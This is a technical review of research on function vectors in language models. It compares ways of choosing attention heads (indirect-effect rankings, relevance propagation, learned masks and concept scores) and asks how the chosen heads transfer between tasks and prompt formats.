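Todd and colleagues reached lower accuracy with their pooled heads on the 34 further tasks than on the six main ones. On prompts without examples, accuracy in GPT-J was 46.1% on the further tasks and 57.5% on the main ones. In Llama 2 70B, it was 74.2% and 83.8%.

Some of the 34 tasks were also used to choose the heads. GPT-J's ranking averages over 18 tasks, so at least 16 of the 34 were not used in it. The six main tasks were probably among the 18, in which case 12 of the 34 were used in the ranking and 22 were new. If the heads did as well on those 12 as on the six main tasks, they averaged about 40% on the 22 new ones.

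That would be a good result, because every task in the ranking has an answer that doesn't appear in the prompt, while many of the other tasks require the model to pick a word from a list. But Todd and colleagues didn't choose separate heads for the new tasks, so it isn't a transfer ratio. For three tasks in GPT-J, the ratio is probably close to 1, because Adler and colleagues found that each task's own top ten shared seven or eight heads with the pooled ten.

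A researcher can test a pooled ranking on new tasks without scoring any heads again. If $\mathrm{AIE}_t$ is a head's average score on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks, the head's pooled score without that task is

$$\mathrm{AIE}^{(-t)} = \frac{T\cdot\mathrm{AIE} - \mathrm{AIE}_t}{T-1}$$

If the researcher leaves capitals out of the average, a head that helps only on capitals scores 0 and drops out of the ranking that is tested on capitals. Closely related tasks should be left out together. Otherwise, the scores on translation into German and Spanish would help determine which heads are chosen for translation into French.

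### Relevance propagation and the AIE

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) compared pooled and per-task selection on the same 47 tasks, using three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The prompts gave each task as an instruction instead of examples. As in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, they corrupted the prompts by replacing the instruction with unrelated tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability.

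They compared the AIE with layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient method that works backwards from the answer and divides the credit for it among the parts of the model. Scoring heads this way takes three steps:

1. Mark the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". Pham and colleagues did this by hand, deleting words from each instruction until any further deletion would have left the task undefined.
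2. Run the model on the intact prompt and propagate credit back from the right answer. Ordinary gradients are noisy in this setting, so the method treats some quantities as constants, such as the scaling factor in each normalisation step, and splits the credit for a product between its factors.
3. For each head, add up the credit for its attention from the last token to the defining words, counting negative values as zero.

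In symbols, the score of head $h$ is

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j\in J}\max\big(\mathcal{R}(A^h_{S,j}),\,0\big)$$

where $J$ is the set of positions of the defining words, $A^h_{S,j}$ is the head's attention weight from the last position $S$ to position $j$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the relevance of that weight to the right answer. A head scores highly if its attention to the defining words helped to produce the answer.

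Pham and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring heads from each ranking and built function vectors in two ways. One added the sum of the heads' means at the best layer they found for the model, and the other put each head's mean back in its own place. They then measured accuracy on prompts with no instructions or examples.

#### Results with pooled heads

When heads were pooled over all the tasks, ranking them by relevance propagation worked better than ranking them by AIE, by up to 19.4 percentage points, in every model and with both kinds of injection. Per-head injection outperformed injecting the summed vector by up to 15.6 points, in every model and with both rankings. This agrees with what Adler and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, although here the summed vector had the advantage of a layer chosen for each model. Pham and colleagues also plot the same comparison with 40 heads.

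The pooled AIE heads largely failed on capitalisation and translation, whereas the pooled relevance heads had some success on both. But when Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the two methods were about equally accurate. The AIE can therefore find suitable heads for individual tasks, and much of the difference must come from averaging the scores.

One explanation is the mix of tasks. In 24 of the 47 tasks, the answer appears in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the fruit from a list of animals, and only three are translation tasks. A head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.10 on all three translation tasks and has no effect on the others has a pooled AIE of 0.006. A head that raises it by 0.02 on only the 24 picking tasks has a pooled AIE of 0.010 and ranks higher, even though its effect on any one task is a fifth as large. Todd and colleagues avoided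 this particular imbalance by ranking GPT-J's heads only on tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

Relevance scores average over the same mix of tasks, so the mix alone can't explain why they do better. The probability scale may also matter. When random tokens replace the instruction, the right French word probably starts with a probability close to zero, and even a strong push towards it raises that probability only slightly. Relevance scores avoid this problem because they come from intact prompts, which the model already answers correctly. One could test this explanation by converting the gains in probability to log-odds before averaging, or by dividing each task's scores by the largest score on that task. Neither change needs new runs if the individual probabilities were saved.

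#### Whether small samples explain the failure

Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason the pooled heads failed. Pham and colleagues used 25 corrupted prompts per task, five for each of five instructions, so each per-task ranking averages over 25 prompts, while the pooled ranking averages over 1,175 prompts from 47 tasks. If the scores vary about equally from prompt to prompt on every task, noise is almost seven times as large in the per-task rankings, which are the ones that worked.

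Noise may still hide a difference between the methods on single tasks. With 25 prompts, the lower places in an AIE ranking are largely due to chance, and with more prompts the AIE might do better than relevance propagation on single tasks.

The pooled result also doesn't test the heads on new tasks, because every task in the evaluation contributed to the average used to choose the single set of 20. Repeating the selection with each task left out in turn, then testing on that task, would show whether the relevance heads also work on tasks that weren't used to select them.

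#### Speed

Relevance propagation scores all the heads with one forward and one backward pass per prompt. Pham and colleagues timed both methods on one graphics card. The last two columns of the table show the time for 1,175 prompts, calculated from their rates.

| Model | AIE, prompts per minute | Relevance, prompts per minute | AIE, total time | Relevance, total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 4.3 hours | 0.8 minutes |
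| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 12.0 hours | 0.9 minutes |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 6.6 hours | 1.0 minutes |

The speed-up from relevance propagation over AIE ranges from 337 to 803 times. Storing the results for earlier tokens during the AIE runs would narrow the gap, but by less than it would for prompts with ten examples, because instruction prompts are short. Relevance propagation also requires someone to mark the defining words in each instruction, and the table leaves out this work. With five instructions for each of 47 tasks, there are 235 instructions to mark. When a prompt uses examples instead of an instruction, it is less obvious which words to mark.

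The top heads in the two rankings were mostly different, and the ones they had in common were in the middle layers. The per-task accuracies are similar, so this is another case in which quite different sets of heads work about equally well.

#### What counts as an error

Pham and colleagues examined all 41 errors that the relevance heads made on antonyms with per-head injection. In 17 cases, the model gave a synonym of the expected word, such as "bad" instead of "evil". In another nine, it began with a prefix or fragment that could lead to a valid answer, such as "imp" for "impolite". Accuracy is 96% when these 26 cases are excluded, which implies about 89% under strict scoring.

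Heads selected on another task may lead the model to a different but equally good word, and a transfer ratio based only on strict accuracy would count that as a failed transfer. The probability or rank of the expected word gives more information. On these errors, the expected word's average rank was 4.3.

In an example outside the test set, Pham and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.2-3B translate into Spanish after the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." With summed AIE heads, the model continued in English. With relevance heads injected separately, it began in English and switched to Spanish, but it replied to the sentence and asked questions instead of translating it. Both the heads and the injection method differed between the two runs, so we can't tell from this example which one changed the output.

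### Heads exchanged between tasks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a large exchange test in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*. They chose heads with a learned mask instead of the AIE, so the results are only indirect evidence about the AIE.

#### Training the mask

For each task, Park and colleagues averaged every head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with ten examples each. They then trained a mask that mixes each head's output on a prompt without examples with this average, using the same rule as Yan and colleagues. The mask's weights all started at 0.5, and 400 steps of gradient descent adjusted them to make the right answer more likely, while the model and the averages stayed fixed. The training did not penalize the number of heads. They injected the mixed outputs only at the last token of the prompt, and the model then generated the rest of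 its answer normally.

Most weights end up close to 0 or 1, although the training objective has no term that encourages this. In Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the 1,024 heads end up with weights above 0.5. Park and colleagues tested whether these heads produce the effect by rounding the weights and patching the heads fully. On 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, patching the heads above 0.5 raised accuracy from 9.9% to 88.9%. Patching the other half instead lowered it to 3.7%, although those means came from the same prompts.

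#### The comparison with function vectors

The table gives average accuracies on the 57 tasks for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples, no intervention | 9.9% |
| Function vector | 33.2% |
| Task vector, at the best layer for each task | 59.1% |
| Heads chosen by sampling sets, patched in place | 73.2% |
| Ten examples | 76.8% |
| Learned mask | 90.0% |

For the function vector, Park and colleagues reused the settings for Llama 2 7B, which sum the outputs of 20 heads and add the result about a third of the way through the model. The mask patches around 500 heads, each in its own place, and is trained to maximise accuracy on prompts without examples. Because the two methods differ in the number of heads, the injection and the training as well as the selection, the gap between 33.2% and 90.0% doesn't measure how much better a mask is at choosing heads.

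The sampling method is a closer comparison for the mask, because it also chooses heads jointly and replaces their outputs in place. The mask beats the sampling method by 17 points and the function vector by 57. Task vectors don't choose heads at all, yet they close almost half of the gap between the function vector and the mask.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test made up of multiple-choice questions, the function vector with these settings lowered the model's accuracy from 18.0% to 1.1%, while the mask raised it to 38.8%. The mask was also faster to obtain. The whole procedure for classifying 1,000 news articles took 22 minutes with the mask and 270 minutes with the function vector, mostly because of the patched runs needed to score the heads.

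#### Results of the exchange

In the exchange test, Park and colleagues kept one task's queries and mean outputs and used the rounded mask from each of the 57 tasks in turn. For each task, they list the three best and three worst masks. The table shows some of these results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task under test | Own heads | Heads from a similar task | Heads from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | 96.7% (adjective from three words) | 3.3% (verb from three words) |
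| Pick the verb from five words | 98.1% | 98.6% (verb from three words) | 1.0% (adjective from three words) |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | 42.4% (first of three) | 5.7% (last of five) |
| Alphabetically last of five words | 39.0% | 31.4% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
| English to French | 81.2% | 80.7% (English to German) | 34.0% (person to instrument) |
| English to German | 68.2% | 71.4% (English to French) | 23.6% (previous item in a sequence) |

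With the average accuracy without intervention, 9.9%, as a rough baseline for every task, the French heads have a transfer ratio of 1.05 on German, the heads for the first of three words have a ratio of 0.43 on the first of five, and the heads for picking verbs have a ratio of −0.08 on picking adjectives. Small advantages over a task's own heads, such as 96.7% against 94.3%, may well be due to chance, especially since they are the best results among 57 masks.

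Park and colleagues conclude that similar tasks share important heads, that dissimilar tasks don't, and that the functions of heads depend strongly on the task. They report the same pattern in three larger models. Some of their results fit these conclusions less well. For example, heads selected for English-French translation score 100% on giving the first letter of a word in lower case, which has little to do with translation. The lists also include only the extremes, so we can't tell from them how well heads transfer between a typical pair of unrelated tasks.

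#### How much of the task is in the mask

The worst results come from opposite tasks, which look very similar. For example, picking the adjective and picking the verb use the same kind of list and the same two kinds of word. Heads borrowed from an opposite task often do worse than heads from unrelated tasks, which suggests that they do more than fail to supply the rule. On the task of picking the alphabetically last of five words, the masks trained on the first of five and the first of three scored 0.0% and 8.1%, while the next-worst of the 57 masks scored 13.3%.

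A likely explanation is that the mask trained to find the first word makes the model find the first word even when the means come from prompts about the last word. Counting how often the model gives the other task's answer would test this.

A mask with 1,024 weights can store a good deal of information about the task it was trained on. The alphabetical tasks show this most clearly. With ten examples, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct picks the alphabetically first of five words 25.7% of the time and the last 21.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random. Its heads' outputs on such prompts can hardly contain clear information about the rule. With trained masks, the same model reaches 96.2% and 78.6%, so the rule must come largely from training the masks.

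Results with a single prompt support the same conclusion. When Park and colleagues took the heads' outputs from one prompt instead of averaging them over 50, accuracy on the 57 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 90.0% to 89.7%. The method also scores more than 13 points higher than prompting with ten examples, which would be surprising if it only restored what the examples supply.

Exchanging masks between opposite tasks therefore partly exchanges the tasks themselves, so the poor results needn't mean that the two tasks depend on different heads. The translation results are better evidence about heads, because the same mask leads to French, German or Spanish depending on which mean activations the experimenter uses. The mean activations must therefore supply the language, and largely the same heads must carry it for all three.

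#### An exchange test for AIE rankings

A ranking by AIE can't store a task in the same way, because each head's score comes from a separate measurement and no training combines the scores. The same exchange test with per-task AIE rankings would therefore be easier to interpret. In GPT-J, it would probably show considerable transfer between antonyms and capitals. The top ten heads for antonyms include seven of the pooled top ten, and those for capitals include eight, so the two lists must share at least five heads.

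The results for 18 tasks could go in a table with a row for each task tested and a column for each task that supplied the heads. Testing all 324 combinations on 40 queries each takes 12,960 runs, only slightly more than scoring GPT-J's heads on a single task. Low accuracy across a whole row suggests a problem with the means or the injection, while low accuracy down a whole column suggests a poor ranking.

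Noise in the rankings can make heads look more specific to a task than they are. To measure this effect, one can rank the heads twice on the same task, using separate corrupted prompts, and test the top heads from each list. If the heads from the second list produce only 80% of the gain from the first, a transfer ratio of 0.8 between different tasks is no evidence that the tasks need different heads.

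### Heads found with examples and with instructions

Davidson and colleagues found little overlap between the top heads selected using examples and those selected using instructions. Different sets of heads can work equally well, so one set might still work in place of the other. To test this, they built mixed function vectors, each using the heads selected with one format and their mean outputs from the other.

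Both mixed vectors gave lower accuracy than the ordinary ones in all cases. The loss was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the means from examples. The exception was the test on shuffled examples in the base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. This difference was clearer when Davidson and colleagues used the best layer for each vector instead of a fixed one. As controls, they built vectors from heads outside both lists and from the lowest-scoring heads, and accuracy fell to the baseline or below.

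Davidson and colleagues also looked at single heads and found that heads chosen with instructions have larger indirect effects on prompts with examples than heads chosen with examples have on prompts with instructions. They interpret this as a sign that following instructions uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for learning from examples are less useful for following instructions.

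Comparing raw effects favours this conclusion because effects are generally larger with examples. In the four main models, the mean score of the top 20 heads is 2.2 to 4.8 times as high with examples as with instructions, so a head of average usefulness would also tend to score higher with examples. Dividing each borrowed head's score by the scores of the heads chosen in that format would be fairer. The accuracies of the mixed vectors have less of this weakness, since one can compare each mixed vector with an ordinary vector built from the same means.

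The lower scores also suggest that a task given by an instruction depends on more heads, each with a smaller effect. If so, a function vector for instructions may need more than 20 heads, and the cut-off excludes heads nearly as good as those included.

#### Using both vectors, or another model's vector

If the two formats use different heads, their function vectors might complement each other. Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than either alone in three of the four main models. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much of the gain comes from the different information in the two vectors.

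Function vectors for instructions work much better in models with further training after the initial stage than in base models. Davidson and colleagues also tested whether a vector from the further-trained version of a model works in its base version. Adding the vector raised accuracy substantially in three base models, nearly to the level it achieves in the further-trained versions. In the Llama-3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative. Where the transfer succeeded, the base model can evidently use the vector even though it is poor at producing one from an instruction.

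### Heads that cause the answer and heads that encode the concept

The same heads can also be selected across formats, even when their outputs differ. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examines this with seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and past tenses. Each relation appears in three formats: examples in English, examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The paper uses two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

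The experimenters ranked heads separately by AIE, averaged over relations and formats, and by a concept score. To calculate a head's concept score, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with whether the two prompts share a relation. A head scores highly if its output for antonyms is similar in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions, and differs from its output for past tenses.

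In all four models, the top five heads by AIE and the top five by concept score share no heads. The two top-20 lists share between zero and four. The overlap grows in longer lists, and in the smaller Llama model the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, while two random sets of that size would share about ten. The two kinds of head are mostly in similar layers.

#### Function vectors depend on the format

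In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that these vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than the concept alone.

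The experimenters then tested how the vectors affect the model, using prompts with three examples of one relation, followed by two English-French translations and a query. The model tends to continue translating, and adding the vector should make it return to the first relation. Without the vector, Llama 3.1 70B responds to the query "salty" by beginning a French word with a probability of 49%, and gives "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose the most after adding a vector for antonyms, and by how many percentage points.

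| Source of the mean outputs | Top heads by AIE | Top heads by concept score |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su", which begins a French word for sweet, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors carried over the language and layout of their source prompts, while the concept vectors produced the English antonym each time. Both methods may look better in this example than they are, because the experimenters chose the number of heads and the strength on antonym prompts. Across relations and models, though, concept vectors from different formats affected the model's predictions more consistently than function vectors did.

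Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and patching single heads didn't identify the heads they are built from as important. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows but can't start one. Choosing heads by how similar their outputs are across formats would therefore give a poor function vector for prompts with no examples.

#### The same heads with different outputs

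The selection method could cause the dependence on format, since patching within one format might favour heads specific to it. To check this, the experimenters took mean outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the highest AIE of any head in Llama 3.1 70B, and how many of the top five heads found this way are also in the ordinary top five.

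| Source of the mean outputs | Corrupted prompt | Highest AIE | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| French examples | English examples | 0.41 | 4 |
| English examples | French examples | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English examples | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French examples | 0.12 | 4 |
| English examples | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French examples | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the six lists contains any of the top five concept heads. Patching into open-ended prompts finds nearly the same heads wherever the outputs come from. Patching into multiple-choice prompts has such small effects that those lists are less informative. The small effects aren't surprising, because the model has to compare four options and name a letter, and the mean output from an open-ended prompt doesn't supply a way to do that.

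The results seem to conflict with the near-orthogonality of the vectors, because means from multiple-choice prompts raise the right English answer by up to 0.23. But a cosine similarity close to zero leaves room for a small shared part. Suppose a head's output in each format consists of a part of length 1 that depends on the format and a part of length 0.3 that represents the relation. If the two format parts are orthogonal to each other and to the relation part, the cosine similarity of the outputs is

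$$\frac{0.3^2}{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.08$$

The two outputs look almost unrelated, although both contain the full relation part. For each format, subtracting the head's average output over all relations would remove most of the format part and show whether the remainders are similar.

The choice of heads transfers between formats better than their mean outputs do. When moving from English to French examples, it seems reasonable to keep the same heads and recompute their means on French prompts. Multiple-choice questions need a new ranking as well as new means. When the experimenters ranked heads separately for each format in Llama 3.1 70B, only three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six of the top ten for multiple choice were in neither of the other lists.
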